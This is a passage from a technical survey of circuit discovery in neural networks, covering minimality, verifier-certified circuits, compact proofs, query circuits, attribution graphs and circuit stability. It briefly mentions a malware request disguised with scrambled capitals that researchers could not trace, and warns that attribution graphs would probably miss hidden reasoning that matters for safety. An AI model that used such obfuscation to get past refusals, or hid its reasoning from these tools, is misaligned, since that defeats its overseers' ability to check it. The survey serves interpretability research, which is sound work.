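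A quasi-minimal circuit contains at least one node whose removal breaks it. The full set of six nodes is quasi-minimal because removing $v_1$ changes the output, even though removing $v_6$ does not. In a locally minimal circuit, removing any single node breaks it. The circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ is locally minimal, but removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves a faithful circuit. In a subset-minimal circuit, removing any combination of nodes breaks it. An example is $\{v_2, v_4\}$, because $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$ and neither node is enough alone. The strongest kind, a cardinally minimal circuit, has the fewest nodes of any faithful circuit. In this example it is $\{v_1\}$, which shares no nodes with $\{v_2, v_4\}$.

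Hadad and colleagues describe the circuit $\{v_1, \dots, v_5\}$ as only quasi-minimal, but it is also locally minimal, since removing any one of the five nodes changes the output. Someone who starts from the whole network and removes nodes one at a time, in any order, will therefore remove $v_6$ and stop at these five, even though a single node would be enough.

Stronger kinds of minimality generally take more checks of whether a circuit is faithful. A binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about $\log_2 n$ checks for $n$ components. It orders the components, removes the first half, and then removes more or fewer depending on whether the rest still works, until it finds a point where removing one more component breaks the circuit. For a network with 72 components, this takes about seven checks. Going through the components once and removing each one that seems unnecessary takes 72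 checks. Repeating that pass until no more can be removed guarantees local minimality, but the number of checks can grow with the square of $n$, reaching about 2,600 for this network.

Even the repeated passes can't guarantee a subset-minimal circuit, because adding a node to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. For example, $\{v_1\}$ may be faithful when $\{v_1, v_2\}$ is not. If adding nodes never made a faithful circuit unfaithful, a property called monotonicity, one pass would be enough to find a subset-minimal circuit.

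### Certifying a circuit over a region

A check usually means running the circuit on a sample of inputs, as with the faithfulness scores for language models. Hadad and colleagues wanted circuits that provably agree with the network on infinitely many inputs, namely all the images close to a given image $x$. They require

$$\lVert f_C(z) - f_G(z) \rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ with } \lVert z - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

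where $f_G$ is the full network, $f_C$ is the circuit with everything else fixed at zero, $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel value may change, and $\delta$ is the difference they tolerate in the output.

A neural network verifier can prove statements like this, but normally about one network at a time. The researchers therefore join the full network and the circuit into a single network that feeds the same image to both and outputs both results. They use the verifier to check whether the two results can ever differ by more than $\delta$. The verifier calculates bounds on the values each layer can take over the whole region. If the bounds are too loose to give an answer, it splits the problem into cases and tries again.

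The same construction can test a circuit against a range of ablation values. The circuit's input image stays fixed, while the components outside the circuit take any values they would have in the full network on an image in the region. A circuit that passes agrees with the network under all of those values, so its faithfulness does not depend on choosing zero or an average as the ablation value.

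The experiments used four small vision models. The one-pass search used three images for each circuit. One version checked candidates only on those images, and the other used the verifier to check the region around each image.

| Images | Components | Circuit size, sampled | Sampled circuits that hold over the region | Circuit size, certified | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
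| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Airport runways | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

Every certified circuit holds over its region by construction, and most are only slightly larger than the sampled ones. Checking on three images is a weak baseline, and a larger sample would probably have caught some of the failures. The sampled searches took less than a third of a second on average, and certification took thousands of times as long.

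Certified circuits can also include most of the network. When Hadad and colleagues required agreement under all outside values possible in the region, the circuits for everyday objects kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters. The zero-ablation circuits in that experiment were just as large, but fewer than half of them passed the same test.

Certifying both the region of images and the outside values can also make one pass enough to find a subset-minimal circuit. This holds if the outside values cover at least the same region and any mixture of possible values also counts as possible. Adding a component then can't make a faithful circuit unfaithful, because the circuit already worked with every value that component could have, including its real one.

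Monotonicity also helps find the smallest circuit, through the hitting-set idea that Bassan and colleagues applied to features. If removing a set of components from the full network breaks agreement, that set is a blocking set, and every faithful circuit must include at least one of its components. The smallest circuit is the smallest set that overlaps every blocking set. The researchers gathered only the blocking sets of up to three components, which gives a lower limit on the smallest circuit's size. In some runs on the digit network, the one-pass search found a circuit whose size matched this limit, which proves that no smaller one exists.

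Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models. The best verifiers now work on networks with millions of parameters, but transformers remain a major difficulty. Hadad and colleagues' digit network has 10,479 parameters.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that the discovered circuit would stay the same under a limited number of changes to the dataset. The method uses randomised smoothing, repeating the search with random parts of the data deleted, and a rule for leaving components undecided. Its circuits were also more compact and worked better on unfamiliar data. Unlike a verifier, the method doesn't establish that the circuit agrees with the model on every input near the ones tested.

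### Understanding as a shorter proof

Verification can also measure how good an explanation is. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers and looked at whether understanding a model made the proof shorter. They trained 151 models, each with one attention head and no feed-forward layers, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

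Running a model on all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences proves exactly how accurate it is. This brute-force proof doesn't require understanding how the model works, but it takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. Adding one more number to the sequence would multiply that by at least 64.

Each model's attention head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers has almost no effect. Gross and colleagues used this simple mechanism to write shorter proofs, in which a program computes a limit from the model's weights and they prove mathematically that the limit is never too high.

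One proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the model is right on simplified sequences, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it must also be right on sequences that mix those numbers. Checking only the simplified sequences takes about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees 95.3% accuracy on average. A shorter proof also relies on attention rising steadily with the size of a number and hardly depending on the last number in the sequence. It takes about $2^{21}$ operations but guarantees only 70.2%.

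The guarantee gets weaker because the proofs assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. Other researchers would replace an unexplained part with zero or an average, but the proof replaces it with whatever values do the most harm. The more faithful the explanation, the less harm those values can do. Some of the short proofs treat the table of attention scores as a single pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", and leave out the rest. Their guarantees tended to be better for models in which that pattern was more dominant, even though the proofs were equally long.

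*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading explanations found by any method. The strength of the guarantee measures accuracy, and the length of the proof measures simplicity. The combination is attractive because improving one worsens the other. An explanation that leaves out half the mechanism may be short, but its guarantee will be weaker. The operation counts omit the work of finding the mechanism and writing the proofs, and Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies for these models. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues have since applied the approach to networks trained on group operations, a family of algebraic tasks.

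The main obstacle to using this on larger models is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless noise. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices together. Each matrix is close to a simple pattern, with a small remainder that has no structure anyone can describe. In the real model, the remainders mostly don't reinforce one another, so the total error is small. But a proof that replaces each matrix with its simple pattern has to allow for the worst possible combination of remainders. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless. Multiplying the matrices out in full avoids this problem, but then the proof is no longer short.

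The error that can be ruled out is often much larger than the error that typically occurs. For example, a hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but without knowing the signs, one can only guarantee that the total is at most 100. Worst-case errors also multiply across the many layers of a language model. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the actual errors stay small. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens, which would give up the guarantee.

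Compact proofs are also of little use for grading an explanation of a single answer. Running the model once already proves what it outputs on one prompt, so an explanation can shorten the proof only if it covers many prompts.

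## Explaining the answer to a single query

Researchers have two main ways to find which parts of a model produced its answer to a single prompt. Wu and Barez look for a small query circuit inside the original model. A team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, draws a graph of the features in a replacement model.

### Why scores from one prompt are noisy

Attribution scores from a single prompt are too unreliable to identify a query circuit well, although it should be easier to find than a task circuit because it only has to work on one prompt. On the Mary and John task, Wu and Barez limited each circuit to 1,000 of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges. A task circuit, built from scores averaged over many prompts, recovered about 65% of the model's performance on the dataset. Query circuits, each built from one prompt's scores and tested only on that prompt, recovered less than 50% on average.

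One reason is that gradients are noisy, so an edge that carries something irrelevant can get a high score by accident. Averaging over a dataset lowers the scores of edges that score high only occasionally, but with one prompt there is nothing to average. The other reason is that the scores ignore combinations of edges. Calculating the gradient at more points between the corrupted prompt and the original didn't help. *IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2026) searches for all of a circuit's parts together instead of scoring each one separately, but it looks for task circuits.

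The problem is worse on harder questions. On MMLU's astronomy questions, the method beat a random choice of edges only when its circuits included about 100,000 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's 386,713 edges. Either the model uses about a quarter of its edges to answer such a question, or the method was choosing the wrong ones.

### Ten circuits for one question

Wu and Barez noticed that when the circuit found from a prompt failed, a circuit found from a paraphrase of the prompt sometimes worked on the original. Their method, best-of-N sampling, makes use of this. For an MMLU question, GPT-4o writes nine paraphrases of the question and leaves the answer options alone. The researchers score every edge on the original and on each paraphrase, then build one circuit from the top edges in each of the ten sets of scores. They run all ten circuits on the original question and keep the most faithful:

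$$\hat{C} = \arg\max_{C \,\in\, \{C_0, \dots, C_9\}} \text{NDF}(C),$$

where $C_0$ comes from the question itself, the others come from its paraphrases, and NDF is the faithfulness score that Wu and Barez designed for single queries.

What the circuit explains depends on the corrupted prompt. Here the corrupted prompt keeps the four options but replaces the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" The edges outside the circuit therefore still carry whatever the model computes from the options alone, and the circuit only has to supply what depends on the question. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark instead relabels the options, for example from letters to numbers. Wu and Barez argue that circuits found that way mostly show how the model matches labels.

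Across nine MMLU subjects, circuits with 5,000 edges (1.3% of the total) had an average faithfulness of 0.6. Using scores from the original question alone, it took about 200,000 edges to reach that level, more than half of the model's edges. Averaging scores over the question and its paraphrases was no better, possibly because it lowers the scores of edges that matter only for the original. Because circuit size depends so heavily on the search method, a large circuit is poor evidence that the model's computation is spread out. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 5,000 edges (0.3%) reached a faithfulness of 0.4, while scores from the original question alone did not reach that level even with 300,000 edges.

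A score of 0.6 is less impressive than it sounds, because random circuits score 0.1 to 0.2 on these questions. It is also an average, so the circuits could be near-perfect for some questions and useless for others.

### Choosing the winner by its score

Best-of-N sampling chooses a circuit for its high score and then reports that score. If each candidate had a probability $q$ of matching the model's answer by luck, the probability that at least one of ten would match is

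$$1 - (1 - q)^{10},$$

assuming the candidates are independent. For $q = 0.1$, this is 65%. Luck is a serious possibility because the circuit has to match only one number, the difference between the right option's logit and the average of the wrong ones.

In an appendix, Wu and Barez report controls in which they drew ten circuits of random edges for each question and kept the best. These random circuits scored about 0.2 until they had more than 50,000 edges, so picking the best of ten can't by itself explain a score of 0.6 with 5,000 edges. However, small random circuits are a weak control because few of their edges carry anything relevant.

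Two other controls start from the original question's scores. In one, the researchers added random noise to the scores nine times and built a new circuit each time. In the other, they replaced 10% or 30% of a circuit's edges with unused ones. Both controls produced some small, faithful circuits for the astronomy questions, although paraphrases worked better. Random noise contains no information about the question, so part of the improvement seems to come from trying ten times to find a circuit, starting from one that is roughly correct. The resulting circuits may contain connections that the model uses, or only a combination that happens to produce the right number.

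A better test would choose the circuit with one measurement and score it with another, such as the probabilities of all four options or a second corrupted version of the question. Wu and Barez don't report a test like this, so 0.6 probably somewhat overestimates how well the chosen circuits match the model.

They do offer evidence that the circuits share a mechanism. For one Mary and John prompt, they compared seven circuits of 500 edges each: a task circuit, the prompt's own circuit, and circuits from five paraphrases. All seven contained the same 66 edges, whereas seven random sets of that size would almost never share even one. Another 23 edges were missing only from the prompt's own circuit, which shows how much can be missed by relying on a single set of scores. But applying one scoring method to similar sentences should produce some overlap whether or not the circuits are faithful.

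Wu and Barez also removed each circuit and tested the rest of the model, which scored about as badly as a random circuit. The same was true for circuits found by the weaker methods, so the test doesn't distinguish good circuits from bad ones.

An experiment on gender bias is more informative, because it measures something that wasn't used to choose the circuits. Wu and Barez took prompts on which GPT-2 Small strongly favoured a stereotypical pronoun, found ten circuits for each, and kept the 32 prompts whose best circuit had a faithfulness score above 0.8. They then used sparse autoencoders to identify gender-related features in each prompt's best and worst circuits. The gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" initially averaged 0.542. Setting the features from the best circuits to zero reduced it by 0.063, compared with 0.011 for those from the worst. The faithfulness score therefore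 seems to reflect something real about the model, but even the features found through the best circuits accounted for only about 12% of the bias.

### Attribution graphs

A query circuit's nodes are whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, each of which does many things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses nodes that are easier to interpret, but its method requires studying a substitute for part of the model. It builds on *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda), which used transcoders to trace circuits through feed-forward layers.

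The researchers first trained a cross-layer transcoder to imitate all of a model's feed-forward layers. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024. When the transcoder replaced the research model's feed-forward layers, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The researchers had left out prompts that the model completed correctly with high confidence.

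A substitute that agrees with the model half the time can't reliably explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a "local replacement model" for each prompt. They fix how much each head attends to each position, and the scale used in normalisation, at the values from the original model's run on that prompt. They also add back the transcoder's errors, which are the differences between each feed-forward layer's real output and the transcoder's version of it. The local model's output then matches the original's exactly, but because the researchers built it to match, this isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

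With attention and normalisation fixed, each feature's direct effect on a later one is linear. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of all the direct routes between them. The edges into a feature add up to its input, which determines whether it becomes active. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the likeliest next tokens, and the errors. Error nodes affect other nodes but have no incoming edges, so a researcher who traces an answer back to an error can go no further.

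Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, the researchers ignore the signs of the edges and rescale them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. If $\hat{A}$ is the matrix of rescaled edges, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I.$$

Pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

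Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features and tokens instead of errors. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens. The completeness score also counts partial explanations. It is the average, over nodes, of the share of each node's input that doesn't come from errors, with more weight on influential nodes. Suppose the output depends on one feature, and that feature gets half its input from the prompt and half from an error. The replacement score is 0.5. None of the output's input comes directly from an error, and half of the feature's does, so the completeness score is the average of 1 and 0.5, or 0.75, if the two nodes count equally.

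For one prompt from a patent document, the graph from the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. Nodes removed by pruning count as errors, so a smaller graph is also a less complete one. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for a prompt in which the model completes an acronym:

| Share of influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness |
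|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

### Testing the graph on the original model

A graph describes the local replacement model, so researchers have to test its accuracy on the original model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". Another route led from Dallas to "Austin" without passing through the Texas features. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the Texas step, though it doesn't show how much the answer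 normally depends on the direct route.

In a broader test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in each graph and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. They also made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably in later layers.

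Successful interventions can look more convincing than they are. Because Ameisen and colleagues kept attention fixed while intervening, a feature's direct effect on another was almost certain to agree with the graph, so only effects that pass through intermediate features really test it. They also usually changed whole groups of features at once, tried several ranges of layers, and used the range with the largest effect. Choosing the range this way is a milder form of the selection problem in best-of-N sampling.

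Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then, what they found covered only a small part of the model's mechanism. In one failure, the model was asked what year the Second World War ended and chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature active just after the letter B, but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that depended on attention patterns, which the method takes as given. In another, a request for malware was disguised with scrambled capitals and misspellings. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

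Other groups can now make these graphs. Anthropic released tools for openly available models in May 2025, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is an open library for training cross-layer transcoders and building graphs from them, and it cites later work that also traces attention. People still do much of the interpretation. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the method to models that also take images, human experts work out the final circuit from the graph.

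### Choosing between the two

The faithfulness scores for the two methods aren't comparable. A query circuit consists of the model's own components, and its score measures how close its output is to the model's. An attribution graph belongs to a local model that already gives the right output, and its replacement score measures how much of that output comes from readable parts. Wu and Barez didn't build attribution graphs for their questions, so there is no comparison of the two methods on the same questions.

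Query circuits do have one advantage on multiple-choice questions, because their edges include the inputs to each head's query and key, which determine which positions the head attends to. A query circuit can therefore include the step missing from the graph about the war. It would identify the components involved in choosing 1945, but not what information they pass on.

An attribution graph with 55 nodes, most of them features that someone can label, is far easier to read than a circuit with 5,000 edges between unlabelled components. Wu and Barez acknowledge that people struggle to inspect circuits with even hundreds of edges, and their method cannot automatically condense or label them.

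They did try to interpret one smaller circuit, with 100 edges, for GPT-2 Small's continuation of "The doctor said that". They used sparse autoencoders to list up to 30 strongly active features at each node, then inspected the circuit by hand. Features related to men became more prominent from the middle layers on. One late feed-forward layer had features for men but none for women, and no node showed the opposite pattern. But another layer had features for women even though neither of the two nodes feeding into it did, so either the circuit or the list of features was incomplete.

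The labels in an attribution graph can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues initially thought, from examples of text alone, that one feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku represented sums ending in 5. They then found that it becomes active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. They could correct the label by testing every pair of two-digit numbers, but such a complete test isn't possible for a feature related to, say, refusing harmful requests. To make a graph readable, they also group similar features by hand and leave out parts they consider obvious, and they don't measure how much of the model's behaviour the simplified graph still explains.

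Query circuits take less work to obtain. With nine paraphrases, Wu and Barez took an average of 132 seconds to find and test a circuit for an astronomy question in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Conmy and colleagues' ACDC, which measures true effects, took about five hours for one Mary and John prompt in GPT-2 Large. Researchers who use a cross-layer transcoder have to train it before they can draw the first graph. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end Nvidia processor, for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. The same transcoder then works for every prompt, but someone has to read each graph separately. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained reader can spot important mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one or two hours, not counting follow-up tests.

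The graph is usually the better choice for explaining why a model gave a particular answer, if a good transcoder already exists. A query circuit is more useful for finding which of the model's own components to examine or ablate. Neither is enough to rule out hidden reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very probably miss computations that matter for safety, so finding nothing suspicious in a graph is only weak evidence that no hidden reasoning took place.

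### Long answers

Both methods explain the choice of one token. That is enough for a multiple-choice question answered with a single letter, but a reply to a user can be a thousand tokens long, and the model runs separately to choose each one. Finding a query circuit takes 132 seconds in a model with only about a billion parameters, so finding one for every token would take about 37 hours. Reading a thousand attribution graphs at one or two hours each would take a person six months to a year of full-time work.

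Longer text makes each graph bigger because every token adds more active features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces only the 7,500 most influential features, since larger graphs are difficult to fit in memory. It also starts from just enough candidate next tokens to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten.

Researchers could skip most instances of words like "the" and explain only the tokens that determine the content of an answer. Choosing those tokens is difficult because a decision can come well before the word that reveals it. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku write a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made the model write a different line ending in "habit".

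Tracing a graph back from "rabbit" led to the line break and helped explain the whole second line, whereas explaining only the line's first word might have missed the rhyme. Explaining one well-chosen token can therefore make many other explanations unnecessary. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either the model hadn't planned the others, or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word.

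Explanations of later tokens also depend on what the model has already written. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) examines a model trained to reason at length, which sometimes writes "Wait" before reconsidering. The paper's graphs show only what the reasoning training changed. Part of the influence on one "Wait" came directly from earlier words of the same kind, which suggests that the model was partly repeating a pattern. A full explanation of why it began to reconsider would have to explain those earlier words too. Likewise, if a model reasons for several pages and then chooses option A, a faithful explanation of the letter might show only that the model copied the conclusion of its reasoning.

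Wu and Barez wrote that no study had fully solved the problem of explaining outputs of several tokens. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) addresses part of this problem by tracing selected tokens in a model's written reasoning and producing a compact graph for each sentence. This gives the reader one explanation per sentence instead of one per token, but each graph covers only the selected tokens, and the reader still has to work out how one sentence led to the next.

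## What explained queries show about the rest of the model's behaviour

An explanation of one answer helps to predict other answers only if the model produces them in the same way. Researchers who look for task circuits usually assume this, since they average attribution scores over all their prompts and report a single circuit. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested this assumption, first with prompts from two different tasks and then with prompts from one.

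### One circuit for two tasks

The first experiment mixed arithmetic with entity binding. In the arithmetic prompts, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct completes sums such as "10 + 50 =". In the entity-binding prompts, it must track where things are. For example, one prompt puts medicine in box D and a rose in box C, and the model must complete a sentence about what box D holds. Rai and colleagues used 600 prompts to find each circuit, kept the top-scoring 5% of the model's edges, and tested the circuit on 200 new prompts from each task. The scores below are normalized faithfulness, where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches the corrupted run.

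| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on arithmetic | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither the arithmetic circuit nor the entity-binding circuit works on the other's task, so the model presumably handles the two tasks differently. Yet the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone. Someone who saw only its scores would have no reason to suspect that it combined two mechanisms. The combination is visible in its edges, of which 15% appear only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, 28% in both, and 2% in neither.

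These percentages also suggest that a limit of 5% allows many more edges than one task needs. All three circuits have the same number of edges, so the mixed circuit contains only 43% of the arithmetic circuit's edges, and it still scores 0.92 on arithmetic. More than half of the arithmetic circuit was apparently unnecessary. A stricter limit might have left too few edges for both mechanisms and lowered one of the scores.

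### Variants of one task

A broadly defined task can accidentally combine questions that the model answers using different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the difficulty, the wording or the kind of label. One variant of the Mary and John task adds a third person, and another replaces the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". In entity binding, some variants ask about the first of eight boxes and others about the last.

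The researchers then took pairs of variants that differed in one respect and ran each variant's circuit on the other's prompts. They counted a failure when the swapped-in circuit scored lower than the variant's own by more than the noise in the test sets. They compared 136 pairs across three models.

| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Works neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 3 | 14 | 4 |
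| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Almost three-quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect that task, where some of the failures are large. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, the circuit for the first box scores 0.93 on questions about that box but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

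Rai and colleagues regard the seven pairs that fail both ways as their best evidence of different mechanisms within a task. The 86 one-way pairs are harder to interpret because one variant's mechanism could include the other's, or the two could partly overlap.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes one-way transfer that did not indicate two mechanisms. The researchers had Pythia models copy a word from an earlier occurrence of the same sequence, using rare words in some datasets and common ones in others. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but circuits found with more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers then took the edges shared by every dataset's circuit and added edges found with only one range of word frequency. Averaged over each model, the added edges helped with other words 81% to 97% as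 much as with the words used to find them. The circuits for rarer words transferred better because they had kept more edges. In Rai and colleagues' study, all circuits keep the same share of edges, so circuit size can't explain the one-way pairs, but differences in difficulty might.

We learn even less from comparing lists of edges. In that largest Pythia model, two circuits found with different samples of equally common words had an overlap of 0.385, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.366 for words of different frequency. Rai and colleagues' pairs had a median overlap of 0.54 when transfer worked both ways and 0.55 when it worked one way. Running a circuit on the other prompts is therefore better than comparing its edges.

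The tests in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* can detect a real difference. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, where direct ablation had already shown that the two rules relied on different components, the circuits differed both in their edges and in what they did.

### Sorting prompts before looking for circuits

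Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts and finding a separate circuit for each group. They score every edge on every prompt and record which edges account for 99% of that prompt's total score. This gives each prompt a list of ones and zeros, with about a million entries for Llama. They compress each list to 20 numbers and use a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts whose numbers are similar. They then run ordinary circuit discovery on each group.

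When given a mixture of whole tasks without any task labels, the algorithm always produced groups that each contained prompts from a single task. For GPT-2 Small, it made four groups of Mary and John prompts and three of repeated sequences. Each circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on prompts from its own task and scored near zero on almost all the others.

Within a single task, the results were weaker. For all seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction, the two variants ended up mostly in different groups, though the researchers had fixed the number of groups in advance because the algorithm otherwise made too many. The circuits from these groups clearly covered different variants in four of the seven cases, and less clearly in a fifth. Random groups showed such a division in two of the seven cases. For the remaining 129 pairs, grouping by attribution scores was not consistently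 better than grouping at random.

The method therefore finds large differences and misses most of the subtle ones. It is still useful because nobody has to guess beforehand which variants to write. But Wu and Barez found that scores from single prompts are noisy, so some groups may reflect noise or wording instead of mechanism. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses to test. They leave open how to assign a new prompt to a group, which is necessary before using the group's explanation to predict an answer.

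### Circuit stability

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, measures how much a model's circuits change from one part of a task to another. The measure avoids choosing a size for the circuit by giving every edge a score. For sub-task $s$, the score $c_s(e)$ of edge $e$ is the average effect of patching that edge on the sub-task's prompts. Sun ranks the edges by score for each sub-task and compares the rankings using Spearman's correlation $\rho$, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. If $\mathcal{S}$ is one way of dividing the task into sub-tasks, the model's stability is

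$$\inf_{\mathcal{S}} \; \mathbb{E}_{s, s' \sim \mathcal{S}}\left[\rho(c_s, c_{s'})\right].$$

This is the average similarity between two sub-tasks, with more weight given to common sub-tasks. If the task can be divided in several ways, the lowest average is used.

Sun applied this to addition in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. Each of the 64 sub-tasks was a combination of lengths for the two numbers, from one to eight digits each. Linking all pairs of sub-tasks with a correlation of at least 0.6 produced about five families: both numbers have the same length, the first is longer, the second is longer, the lengths differ by one, or the second has a single digit. At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 sub-tasks joined into one family. Two sub-tasks in the same family may be linked only through others, so their own correlation can be below the threshold.

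The model's accuracy also varied between these families. It got 70% of sums right when a six-digit number came before a two-digit one, but 47% in the opposite order. It got 67% right for two six-digit numbers and 48% for two seven-digit numbers, but only 22% for a six-digit number followed by a seven-digit one. An explanation based only on sums of equal length would give little reason to expect that drop. Circuits and accuracy are correlated, but that doesn't establish that the change of circuit causes the errors.

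How much a circuit should vary depends on the task, so high stability isn't always desirable. Sun tested Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on evaluating logical expressions. Adding brackets to an expression that contains only "not" never changes the answer, but the model's circuits changed and its performance fell by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", brackets can change the answer, so a good model should respond to them. Phi-1.5's circuits changed there too, but its performance was much steadier.

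In a third experiment, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B judged statements about sport, with and without writing out their reasoning first. Writing out the reasoning made them more accurate and made their circuits more similar across five random parts of the dataset. Random parts contain the same kinds of questions, so this measures variation between samples instead of between sub-tasks, as Sun acknowledges.

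A model can also score low on stability when it carries out the same procedure through different edges. Sun still counts this against the model, arguing that a model with duplicate mechanisms is more complicated and should generalise less well. That is reasonable for predicting performance, but someone who wants to know whether an explanation still holds would need to distinguish this case from one where the procedure itself changes.

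### From one prompt to the next

Explaining a single query seems safer than explaining a task that may contain several mechanisms, but the explanation may not apply to any other query. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports an extreme case involving two prompts from the same task. On the second prompt, the full model favoured one answer by 0.120 in probability, and that prompt's own circuit favoured it by 0.072, but the first prompt's circuit favoured the opposite answer by 0.224. On the first prompt, the second prompt's circuit worked fairly well, scoring 0.257 against 0.336 for the first prompt's own circuit. One pair of prompts can't show how common such reversals are.

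*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures how much single-prompt circuits have in common, using 1,000 prompts for each of six tasks in five models. Each prompt's circuit was the top-scoring 10% of components, and the task circuit was every component that appeared in at least half of those circuits. The task circuit typically covered 88.6% of a prompt's circuit when the components were whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, but only 3.9% when they were single neurons.

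The circuits made of whole components recur from prompt to prompt, but they are not very specific to the task. Removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own, with a difference of 0.7 percentage points under one scoring method and 5.4 under another. Many of the same feed-forward layers appeared in every task's circuit. But removing a task's own neurons did far more damage than removing another task's neurons. An explanation based on large components may therefore apply to the next prompt mainly because the model uses those components for nearly everything. An explanation based on neurons is more specific but may hold for only one query.

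The scoring method also affects these comparisons. The circuits that two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, less than the 0.56 overlap between circuits that one method found for different tasks. Anyone checking whether an explanation carries over to a new query should use the same method for both queries.

### Choosing a unit for each claim

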